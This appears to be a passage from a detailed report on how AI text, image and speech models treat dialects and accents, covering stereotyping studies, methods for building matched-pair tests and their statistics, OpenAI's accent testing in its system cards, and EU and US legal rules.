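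Imitation caused problems in other varieties too. Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers rate replies to messages in the ten varieties. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, ratings for stereotyping rose by 10% in the eight less prestigious varieties, and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension and more warmth than GPT-3.5's, but ratings for stereotyping were another 14% higher. A Singaporean called one reply "slightly cringeworthy", and an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Others enjoyed the experience, including a Nigerian who was glad that ChatGPT responded "like people like me".

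A model can also be disrespectful when it replies in a standard variety. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told to imitate the writer's dialect, its replies to the eight varieties scored 25% higher for demeaning content and 15% higher for condescension than its replies to standard American and British English. The messages came from different sources, including letters, tweets and Reddit posts, so their content may explain part of the gap. All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may imitate dialects more convincingly, which might reduce complaints about exaggeration but wouldn't satisfy people who object to a machine using their dialect at all.

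Wanting a model to understand a dialect is different from wanting it to speak the dialect. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black Americans who used AI writing tools, found that participants wanted the tools to recognise and interpret AAE accurately. They complained that automatic corrections distorted what they meant, and one said that a tool would miss "those little cultural and Black people isms". A developer could respond to these complaints without making the model write in AAE.

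### A standard for each kind of output

The people who set these standards also affect what a test looks for. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 research papers and 28 articles and reports for the public. The research focused on technical ways to detect bias and usually traced harm no further than the training data, while the public texts attributed it to historical and systemic forces. The 28 texts are too small a sample to represent public opinion, but the criticism of the research also applies to dialect tests. Researchers can easily measure a shift in skin tone without asking any AAE speakers whether they mind it, and none of the surveys above asked about images. Dialect speakers should help decide which differences count as faults, as well as rate a model's outputs afterwards.

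The table gives a defensible standard for each kind of output. A developer could meet several of these standards by making a model worse for SAE users, so each group's scores matter as well as the gap between them. How large a gap is acceptable for release is a separate decision.

A filter may have to take dialect into account to achieve equal false positive rates across dialects. Reclaimed slurs are the hardest cases, because the same sentence may be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. Noting departures from SAE is not a fault when an examiner has asked the model to mark an exercise in formal SAE, but those departures give the model no reason to call the writer lazy or unsuitable for a job.

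The evidence supports letting users choose the dialect of a model's replies. Most speakers of African American English in the largest study preferred Standard American English (SAE), but about 30% didn't, so imposing either dialect on everyone would disappoint many people. SAE is the safer default for text, although it continues to favour people who already write it.

| Output | Defensible standard | Is it disputed? |
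|---|---|---|
| Content of images | Equal fidelity to what the user meant in every variety | Hardly, except when context doesn't settle which meaning of a word the user intended |
| People in images | The same mix of people in every variety when the prompt leaves their appearance open, and a reasonable mix to begin with | Yes, because some users may welcome personalisation and people disagree about the right mix |
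| Answers and transcripts | Equal accuracy for the same questions, and transcripts that keep the speaker's own grammar | Hardly |
| Safety filters | Equal false positive rates for harmless requests, without missing more harmful ones | Partly, because of reclaimed slurs |
| Judgements of competence or character | No change when only the dialect or accent changes | Partly, because some tasks assess formal SAE |
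| Advice and recommendations | Equal quality, with no assumptions about the user's tastes or abilities based on dialect | Yes, because dialect can be a useful clue to where somebody lives |
| Dialect of replies | The user chooses, and the model doesn't imitate a dialect without being asked | Yes, especially over the default and whether a machine should use some dialects at all |

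## How to build a test that isolates dialect

A developer can hold a model to these standards only if the test separates the effect of dialect from other differences between requests. The usual method is to compare matched pairs of requests that have the same meaning but use different varieties. The developer has to choose the varieties, write or record the pairs, score the outputs and work out whether a gap in the scores could be due to chance. A mistake at any of these steps can create a gap that has nothing to do with dialect, or hide a real one.

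### Which varieties to test

Varieties with many speakers are obvious candidates for testing. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions in five dialects, lists 250 million speakers for Indian English and 33 million for African American English (AAE). But a variety with more speakers doesn't necessarily face more prejudice, since preliminary text experiments found weaker prejudice against Indian English than against AAE. The choice also depends on who uses the product. A voice assistant for a British bank needs testing on British regional accents more than on Singaporean English. Usage records can show who the users are, although they undercount dialect speakers who switch to a standard variety to be understood.

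Dialect atlases help a developer avoid testing several varieties that are nearly the same. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE) rates how common each of 235 features is in each of 75 varieties, based on the work of 87 linguists. It covers only grammar, so a developer can't use it to choose accents or dialect words. Dialect words caused image generators more trouble than grammar did.

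Dialects also differ greatly in their distance from the standard variety. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, translated the same exam questions into five Arabic dialects and measured how much vocabulary each shared with Modern Standard Arabic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saudi Arabic scored 0.70 and Moroccan 0.41, so good results on Saudi Arabic would be weak evidence of good results for Moroccan users. These distances depend on the subject matter. An earlier study of travel phrases placed Moroccan relatively close to the standard and Saudi much further away.

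### Writing the pairs

Pairs written by native speakers are the best evidence for text and image models, because a human writer can keep the meaning the same while using phrasing that speakers actually use. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced 1,216 reasoning questions that people had rewritten in AAE.

Human translation still needs checking. For the Arabic questions, one person translated, a native speaker reviewed the result and a third person settled disagreements. Other native speakers then scored a sample and found inaccuracies in about 5% of the translations. Some Emirati versions used Saudi words, and some Syrian translators had conveyed the general idea instead of translating the text closely, so the team revised both sets. For *DialectGen*, Zhou and colleagues had two speakers check every pair and discarded over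 a third of their prompts.

A cheaper method is to convert text with software. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) uses 189 rules to convert Standard American English (SAE) into 50 English dialects. The software analyses a sentence's grammar to find where each rule applies. One rule for Singaporean English would turn "the boy was scolded by the teacher" into "the boy give the teacher scold". The software always applies a rule if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. Developers can switch on one feature at a time, which helps find the cause of a problem.

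The rules are less reliable in combination than individually. Native speakers judged each rule they evaluated to be right more than 81% of the time, and most rules over 95%. But only 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English were acceptable. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the larger number of changes in Indian English. If each of eight changes had a 95% chance of being right, all eight would be right only 66% of the time.

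The software also changed only 21.6% of the Chicano English questions, compared with 85.4% of the Indian English ones. If a model lost 5 points of accuracy on the changed Chicano English questions and none on the rest, its average loss across all the Chicano English questions would be only about 1 point. A developer should therefore report results for the changed questions separately.

Rules also miss conversational habits. On the 1,216 reasoning questions, models' accuracy fell less when AAE features were inserted into SAE text by rule than when people wrote the AAE, so a test based on rules alone can understate the gap.

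Gupta and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite questions from 12 existing tests, showing it three example sentences for each dialect. Native speakers rated samples of the translations, and the average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were at least 6.02 out of 7. To avoid testing unchanged questions, the researchers then removed translations that were nearly identical to the original. The remaining questions contain more dialect than usual, so the measured gaps are probably larger than a typical user would experience.

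Some of the results are too erratic to attribute to dialect with confidence. Reasoning step by step, DeepSeek-v3 solved 86% of one set of programming problems in AAE but only 74% in SAE. On questions about which noun a pronoun refers to, it scored 52% in AAE and 88% in SAE, but a small translation error can change the correct answer to such a question. GPT-4o produced the translations, rated their fluency, and was one of the five models tested. A developer would do better to use a different model for each role.

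### Whether models write realistic AAE

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three small models write tweets in AAE and compared them with about 110,000 real tweets likely to contain AAE. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contained each feature.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
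|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Completive "done" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| Double negative | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

Each model distorts the dialect in its own way. Prompts written by Llama for an image test would use "ain't" nearly four times too often and habitual "be" hardly at all, and in *DrawL* those two features shifted skin tones in opposite directions. When the models wrote imaginary interviews with African Americans, they kept returning to poverty, gangs and escape through basketball. Prompts with these themes would test how a model responds to the themes as well as to the dialect.

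The figures for rare features are less certain than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their software detected habitual "be" with 99% accuracy, but fewer than 1 in 200 sentences contain it, so software that never found it would also be over 99% accurate. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate AAE better.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated continuations written by three models as highly as human ones, or higher, for coherence, AAE features and sounding like something a Black American might say. This is consistent with the counts, because a single sentence can sound right even if the model uses the dialect features in it far too often or too rarely across a thousand sentences. A developer who generates prompts with a model should have speakers of the dialect check each one, and should also compare the whole set with a collection of real speech or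 writing.

The main public source of real speech is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), with recordings and transcripts of over 220 interviews. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning, and GPT-4.1 mini. People may speak less African American English to a stranger or to an interviewer who isn't Black, so the researchers used only interviews by African Americans who knew the speaker well. They took 100 five-turn excerpts and had the models identify five grammatical features, then write the next turn.

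Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognising the features, scoring 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed features and false alarms. But it used them the least in its own writing, with any of the five appearing in only 5.0% of its turns, compared with 7.1% without reasoning, 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the speakers' real next turns. All four percentages come from an older classifier that had found only about 70% of the features on average in the recognition task. The human figure is based on just 100 turns. The recognition scores depend on the labels of one linguist, who wasn't an AAE speaker.

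Real conversation is the best check on whether a test resembles actual use, but it can't isolate dialect because the speakers never said the same things in SAE. Someone can write SAE versions afterwards, as crowdworkers did for the tweets in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, but those versions have to keep the swearing and informality of the originals.

### Real and cloned voices

Cloning software can give every accent the same script at little cost. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured how much such recordings reveal about real speech. They took 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences, made synthetic copies and ran both through speech recognisers. They defined a synthetic set's worth as the number *n* for which:

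$$E\,\bigl|\hat{W}(n) - W\bigr| = \bigl|W(S) - W\bigr|$$

*W* is a recogniser's error rate on all the real recordings, *Ŵ*(*n*) is its error rate on *n* of them chosen at random, *W*(*S*) is its error rate on the synthetic set, and *E* is the average over random choices. A synthetic set is worth 50 recordings if its error rate differs from *W* by as much as the error rate on 50 random real recordings does on average.

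With a built-in voice from XTTS-v2, the 507 copies were worth about 9 real recordings. The best set used voices cloned with Chatterbox, with the background noise and sound quality of the originals added. It was worth 122 real recordings with six recognisers and 70 with 19 recognisers. VoxCPM2 produced the clones most like the original speakers, but they were worth only 3 recordings because the six recognisers' error rates were about 10 points lower on them than on the real speech. Clones that closely resemble the speakers can therefore still make a poor test. The study didn't compare accents, and a set that matches the overall error rate could still misstate the gap between accents.

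Cloning also seems to weaken accents. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial programs to clone 20 speakers of heavily accented Mandarin and 20 speakers of standard Mandarin. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for the accented speakers. They also thought the accented clones sounded less like the original speakers than the standard clones did. Some of the difference between the groups may be due to recording style, because the accented recordings were conversations and the standard ones were made for speech synthesis. When the researchers measured similarity with voice-comparison software, they found no difference between the groups after allowing for how much each speaker's voice normally varies, so a developer can't rely on such software to confirm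 that a clone has kept its accent.

Wei and colleagues tested both synthetic and cloned voices. The two gave similar results in four of five models, but in the smaller Gemma model the effect of accent was 0.125 with synthetic voices and 0.027 with cloned ones. They didn't record people reading the questions, so it's unclear which figure is closer to the effect with human speakers.

A speech test should use real recordings for its main result, with every speaker reading the same text. People fluent in two varieties can record the text in both, which keeps the voice and microphone the same. Voice clones are still useful for trying many questions quickly, if the developer compares a sample of them with real speech.

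### Showing and scoring the inputs

A model can seem more or less biased depending on whether it sees one variety at a time. When Kondapally and colleagues had models rate tweets on 12 traits, the gaps between AAE and SAE generally grew if a model saw both versions at once. They measured each gap with a version of Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average difference between the paired scores}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}}$$

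If SAE tweets score 0.4 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, *d* is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. In DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by an average of 52% when the tweets appeared side by side, and it exceeded 0.5 for 11 of the 12 traits, up from 8. The increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama, so it may not apply to every model.

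The right test format depends on the product. A hiring tool that ranks applicants compares them, so its test should compare dialects side by side. A chatbot usually responds to one user at a time, so a side-by-side test would probably exaggerate its bias.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If half the SAE tweets score 1 point higher than their AAE versions and half score 1 point lower, *d* is 0. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences regardless of direction. Random variation raises this second measure, so a developer needs to know how much the scores change when the model rates the same tweet twice.

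Many tests use another language model to judge the outputs, but the evidence on how reliably these models judge dialect is mixed. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a model's scores for translations into four Arabic dialects were mostly within a point of human scores on average. The gap was larger for the weakest of the three systems tested, and developers most need a reliable judge for weak systems.

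Model judges do worse at assessing whether text sounds right in a less common language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 on grammar but only 0.16 on correct use of Bashkir, which was not statistically significant. The judges also ranked GPT-2 above a much newer model that native speakers preferred. Bashkir isn't a dialect of a widely used language, so judges may do better on AAE. *DialectLLM* (2026), which used model judges for English dialects, still advises using their scores only to compare models. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists studies that never checked their judge.

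A judge can also be biased against the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found cases in which reward models, which score answers during training, reversed their ranking of two answers after researchers converted the text into AAE. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) recommends measuring how consistent a judge's scores are across dialects and how well they match human scores. A developer can avoid part of the problem by showing the judge only the SAE version of the request, as Zhou and colleagues did when scoring images. If the output is in dialect, speakers of that dialect should score at least a sample of it.

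Audio judges can also penalize accents. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, found that UTMOS, a popular program for rating speech quality, gave lower scores to stronger foreign accents even when the speaker was human. People also considered accent when rating how natural a voice sounded. The researchers suggest asking how human the voice sounds and choosing raters who often hear the accent. Matching raters to speakers by accent can introduce another bias, since listeners in *CodecMOS-Accent* gave higher similarity ratings to real speakers who shared their accent.

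### Working out whether a gap is real

Suppose a developer tests 400 matched pairs and scores each output as a success or a failure.

| | Dialect succeeds | Dialect fails |
|---|---|---|
| **SAE succeeds** | 280 | 40 |
| **SAE fails** | 20 | 60 |

The model succeeds on 320 SAE prompts (80%) and 300 dialect prompts (75%), a gap of 5 percentage points. Let *b* be the 40 pairs that succeed only in SAE, *c* the 20 that succeed only in the dialect, and *n* the total. The 95% interval for the gap is approximately:

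$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

This gives 5 ± 3.8, or about 1.2 to 8.8 points. If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 400, the interval would be about −0.8 to 10.8, which includes zero, and the developer might wrongly conclude there was no evidence of a gap. Pairing helps because some requests are hard in any variety, and comparing each request with its own counterpart removes that variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

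McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs with different results. If dialect made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either variety, so about 30 should favour SAE. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{60} \approx 6.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1% of the time.

Testing several varieties makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 23%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by ordering the results from the lowest p-value to the highest and applying a stricter threshold to the lowest. With five tests, the lowest p-value must be below 5%/5, or 1%, the next must be below 5%/4, and so on until one fails. The gap in the example, with a p-value of 0.98%, would only just pass as the strongest of five results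 and would fail as the strongest of six. For many exploratory comparisons, a developer can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, as Lin and colleagues did in VIBE.

The number of outputs is not the sample size. If the developer generates four images from each prompt, the 400 prompts in each variety produce 1,600 images, but images from the same prompt resemble each other. The effective number is:

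$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of images per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,600 images provide as much information as 640 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation makes results look more certain than they are. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, margins of error that account for repeated outputs can be over three times as large as those researchers usually report.

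The simplest solution is to average the outputs for each prompt and analyse the averages. Repeated outputs are still useful because they reduce random variation. In one example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers to 164 programming problems cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

In accent tests, the unit of analysis is the speaker, which is why VIBE's significance test shuffled whole speakers between groups. Suppose speakers with the same accent differ in how well a model understands them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Comparing two groups of four speakers then gives a standard error of about 7 points, however many sentences each person reads. A developer would need about 63 speakers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. In text tests, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point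 gap requires about 470 pairs if 15% of them give different results, as in the example. Detecting a 2-point gap requires about 2,900 pairs.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model treats two varieties equally. If five of 50 pairs succeed only in SAE and three only in the dialect, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −7 to 15 percentage points. To claim equality, the developer should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit in both directions. With a limit of 3 points and 400 pairs, of which 12 succeed only in SAE and 10 only in the dialect, the interval would be about −1.8 to 2.8, and the model would pass.

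*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance and, as a check, compares two sets of outputs from the same model under identical conditions. A dialect test could do the same by running the SAE prompts twice. If it reports a gap between the two runs much more often than its error rate allows, the test is faulty.

### A specification for text, image and speech

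For every kind of model, the developer should name the varieties, the main measures and the largest acceptable gaps before seeing any results. The report should give the scores for each variety and for SAE, along with the interval for the gap. The sample sizes below follow from the examples above and are enough to detect gaps of about 5 points. Detecting smaller gaps takes more pairs or speakers, which raises the cost.

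| | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Pairs written by native speakers and checked by two others | The same, with short and long prompts, and with dialect words and grammar tested separately | Real recordings of the same requests, plus requests in dialect grammar |
| Size for each variety | 500 pairs | 500 pairs, four images per prompt | 65 speakers, each reading the same 20 or more requests |
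| Controls | A second SAE wording, an informal SAE version and random typing errors | The same | A second recording of each request by the same speaker, and transcripts given to the model as text |
| What to measure | Accuracy, refusals of harmless requests and judgements about the writer | Match to the intended meaning, refusals, and the skin tone and gender of people | Word error rate, accuracy, refusals and judgements about the speaker |
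| Scoring | A judge that sees only the SAE request, compared with speakers' scores on a sample | The same, with colours corrected for lighting before measuring skin tone | Transcripts that keep the speaker's grammar, and raters familiar with the accent |
| Unit of analysis | The pair | The pair, after averaging its images | The speaker |
| Check against real use | Real messages or conversations in the dialect | Prompts that dialect speakers write themselves | Unscripted speech, from CORAAL for AAE |

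## What developers report and what rules ask for

OpenAI ran a small test of accents before it released its voice model GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists uneven performance across accents as a risk, describes how OpenAI trained the model to reduce that risk, and reports the test results. OpenAI presented the card as consistent with its voluntary commitments to the White House.

### The GPT-4o voice test

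OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices to make its performance and behaviour "invariant across different user voices". To check whether this had worked, OpenAI turned written questions into speech with Voice Engine, its own speech synthesiser. It made one set of inputs using three of its preset voices and another using 27 samples of English from men and women from a wide range of countries. GPT-4o always replied in the same preset voice.

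OpenAI tested the model on four tasks. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions. MMLU consists of exam questions, and OpenAI used 12 of its subjects, such as anatomy and world religions, leaving out those with a lot of mathematical notation because speech synthesisers read it badly. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word.

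GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the 27 human voices than with the preset ones on all four tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI also tested whether the model followed its safety rules and refused requests consistently across voices, and found no variation.

These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they may seem, because a test with three preset voices can easily miss a gap. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from voice to voice with a standard deviation of *s* points in both sets. The standard error of the difference between the sets is:

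$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{27}} \approx 0.61s$$

To have an 80% chance of being detected, a gap has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.7*s*. If *s* were 2 points, the test would probably miss any gap much smaller than 3.4 points, and if *s* were 5 points, any gap much smaller than 8.5. The lower scores on all four tasks may reflect a small real gap. If accent made no difference and the tasks were independent, all four scores would be lower about 6% of the time, but the tasks weren't independent because they used the same voices.

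OpenAI also compared the 27 samples as a group with the preset voices. If three of the 27 scored 9 points lower than the preset voices and the other 24 scored the same, the group's average would be only 1 point lower. The preset voices, which OpenAI created with voice actors, may differ from the samples in clarity as well as accent. A better comparison would use ordinary speakers with a standard accent, recorded the same way as everyone else.

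The company acknowledged that some errors could come from the synthesiser instead of the model, and that synthetic speech may not reflect real users' intonation, background noise or overlapping voices. It did not mention that synthesis might also weaken accents, as voice cloning seems to have done in later studies.

### What the voice test left out

The GPT-4o test varied the sound of the questions but not their wording, so it couldn't detect problems with dialect grammar or vocabulary. Such problems could affect safety filtering as well as accuracy, because OpenAI ran a text filter over transcripts of users' speech.

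OpenAI published two versions of the GPT-4o system card, with different figures for how often the model answered harmless spoken requests instead of refusing them. The rate is 82% in the PDF and 91% in the web version. In both versions, the rate for text is almost the same as for speech, but neither breaks the rate down by accent.

The accent test also didn't cover opinions about the speaker. In a separate test, OpenAI directly asked GPT-4o to make inferences about people from their voices. It had trained the model to refuse questions such as "how intelligent is this speaker?" but to answer cautiously about a speaker's accent. The released model responded as intended 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an early version. But a model could get a perfect score on this test and still suggest different hobbies to people with different accents, because those people haven't asked it to judge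 them. Several models made such suggestions in experiments by Lin and colleagues.

Other parts of the card concern languages more than accents within a language. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried the model between March and June 2024. Some noticed that it spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. For text, OpenAI and outside researchers translated tests into five African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba, and found that GPT-4o had narrowed the gap between performance in these languages and in English. However, a model can improve in Yoruba without improving in Nigerian English.

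### OpenAI's newer reports

The tests in several of OpenAI's 2026 reports compare models or settings instead of groups of users.

| Report | Inputs | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Synthetic speech in preset and human voices | Two groups of voices |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Prompts designed to produce forbidden images | Standard and "thinking" modes |
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Recordings of real users | New and previous voice models |
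| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Forbidden requests combining text and images | New and previous models |

In the GPT-Live test, OpenAI improved on its 2024 method by using real recordings, after removing personal information and checking that it had the users' permission. It transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and scored it for safety. The examples came from cases that earlier voice models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in normal use. Grouping the recordings by accent could turn this into an accent test, but someone would have to label the accents, and the speakers would not all be making the same requests.

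In its image test, OpenAI checked whether prompts written to break its rules could get past the safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.0. This measures harm that the safeguards miss, so it can't show whether they block harmless prompts in dialect. OpenAI says the safeguards in the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5 have the same foundations, with additions for new risks.

Neither the main part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nor its appendix on the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna contains a comparison by language, accent or dialect. The card is detailed in other areas. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on 54,218 coding tasks to look for unauthorised behaviour, and adjusted scores on health questions for answer length. It also ran separate safety tests in six categories for users under 18, so the card already reports results for one group of users.

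OpenAI could easily adapt an existing test that measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless biology requests. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of them, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor. If native speakers rewrote the requests in African American English (AAE) or Singaporean English, OpenAI could use the same scoring method to measure wrongful refusals by dialect.

A bad result on a test of how a model treats different accents wouldn't necessarily affect its release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets conditions for releasing models, covers risks of severe harm. For Astra, these were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk in the framework's categories was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Performance across accents was not one of those categories.

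The company's announcements for developers give even less information about accents. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a translation model by the number of languages it handles, more than 70 for input and 13 for output. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claims that this model preserves meaning even with regional accents. For a transcription model from December 2025, OpenAI reported lower word error rates on Common Voice and FLEURS, two multilingual collections of recordings. Such averages can hide a gap like the one the independent audit found in gpt-realtime-2, which OpenAI announced alongside the translation model.

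These documents are evidence only about OpenAI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon may report more or less than it does.

### Dialect in academic test suites

Developers could borrow dialect tests from HELM, a broad set of language model tests that Stanford researchers published in 2022. HELM measured how well models predicted tweets in African American English (AAE) and in the English typical of white Americans. It scored them in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. OPT-175B, the best model on this test, needed 2.114 bits per byte for the AAE tweets, about 40% more than the 1.506 it needed for the others. The two sets of tweets were not matched in meaning, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap.

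HELM also converted ordinary test questions by replacing words with AAE equivalents from a list. This method leaves out most of the dialect's grammar.

Three later suites extended HELM to other kinds of model:

- HEIM (2023) applied the same kind of word replacement to captions and gave them to image generators. In about half of the 26 models, people judged that the pictures matched the request less well after changes to dialect or gender. The drops were small. One of the larger ones, in a model called Openjourney, was 0.25 on a five-point scale.
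- VHELM (2024) included questions about images with the wording changed to AAE.
- AHELM (2025), for audio models, tested fairness by comparing male and female speakers. This can't reveal a gap between accents.

The drops in HEIM were much smaller than in *DialectGen*, probably because *DialectGen* replaced words central to the picture, whereas in HEIM a generator can ignore an unfamiliar "dat" and still draw the right scene. HEIM's models are also out of date, so developers can use its methods, but its results are not good evidence about current products.

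### Rules for model developers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks that a language model "may perform less well for non-English languages or certain dialects". The profile suggests measuring performance, including quality of service, across demographic groups and subgroups, and testing in the field with members of those groups. It also warns that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone. But the profile is voluntary and sets no limit on how large a performance gap between groups can be.

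The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for general-purpose models don't mention dialect. Article 53 requires developers to document a model, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The documentation must also cover methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable. A developer that runs a dialect test could record the results there, but the article doesn't require such a test.

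The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models because of what it calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which requires them always to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Widespread discrimination against dialect speakers could count as one, but developers have considerable freedom to decide that it doesn't.

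### Rules for decisions about people

The law requires more when someone uses AI to make decisions about people. For example, one company may train a general-purpose model, another may build a hiring tool with it, and an employer may use the tool.

The AI Act classes software for recruiting and evaluating job candidates as high-risk and places most of the testing duties on the company that builds it. Article 10 requires this company to examine its data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. For a tool that assesses interviews in Munich, there is a good argument that this includes Bavarian. Article 13 requires instructions that describe, where appropriate, how the tool performs for specific groups. The employer must follow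 those instructions, assign a person to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, which were originally due to start in August 2026.

Bias against a dialect may not count as illegal discrimination under EU racial equality law, which covers racial and ethnic origin but doesn't list dialect. A rejected applicant would have to show that the tool put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, which would be difficult for most speakers of Bavarian.

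US employment law links accent to national origin more directly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination based on race or national origin. Under federal regulations, national origin discrimination includes treating people unequally because they have "the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group". That could cover a tool that scores applicants lower because of a Mandarin accent.

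Employers can consider accent when a job depends on being understood. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a Filipino man scored highest of 721 people on a written test for a clerk's job, but the city rejected him after interviewers found his accent hard to understand. A federal appeals court accepted that accent and national origin are often closely linked, but ruled for the city because an employer may reject someone over an accent that "interferes materially with job performance". An employer would find this defence harder to use if screening software had trouble understanding an applicant but people did not, because a clerk's customers are people.

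Native-born speakers of AAE would more naturally argue that the tool discriminates by race. The law doesn't list dialect as a protected trait, so they would have to connect dialect to race. One way is to show disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A matched-pair test could help an applicant by showing that dialect alone lowered the score, but the applicant would also need evidence about who the tool excluded.

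Software companies can't always leave this risk to their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. This early ruling let the case proceed but didn't find that Workday had discriminated.

New York City requires an annual bias audit of some automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. This audit could detect the effects of prejudice against African American English (AAE), unlike a test that names a group in the prompt, because it measures applicants' outcomes. But it couldn't show that dialect was the cause, and a tool could pass while treating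 the AAE speakers among its Black applicants badly.

### US federal policy and the incentive to test

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations against disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so job applicants can still sue, but this order makes a federal investigation of an accent or dialect gap less likely.

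In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Another executive order that month told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. As an example of what it opposed, the order cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images.

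None of these documents forbids developers from testing for dialect, but they affect which tests are attractive to developers. Measuring whether a model understands AAE or a Mandarin accent is easy to defend as an accuracy check, and an agency buying a voice system for the public has a practical reason to want the results. Measuring the skin tones of people in generated images is politically riskier, because correcting a shift could look like the kind of intervention the order criticised.

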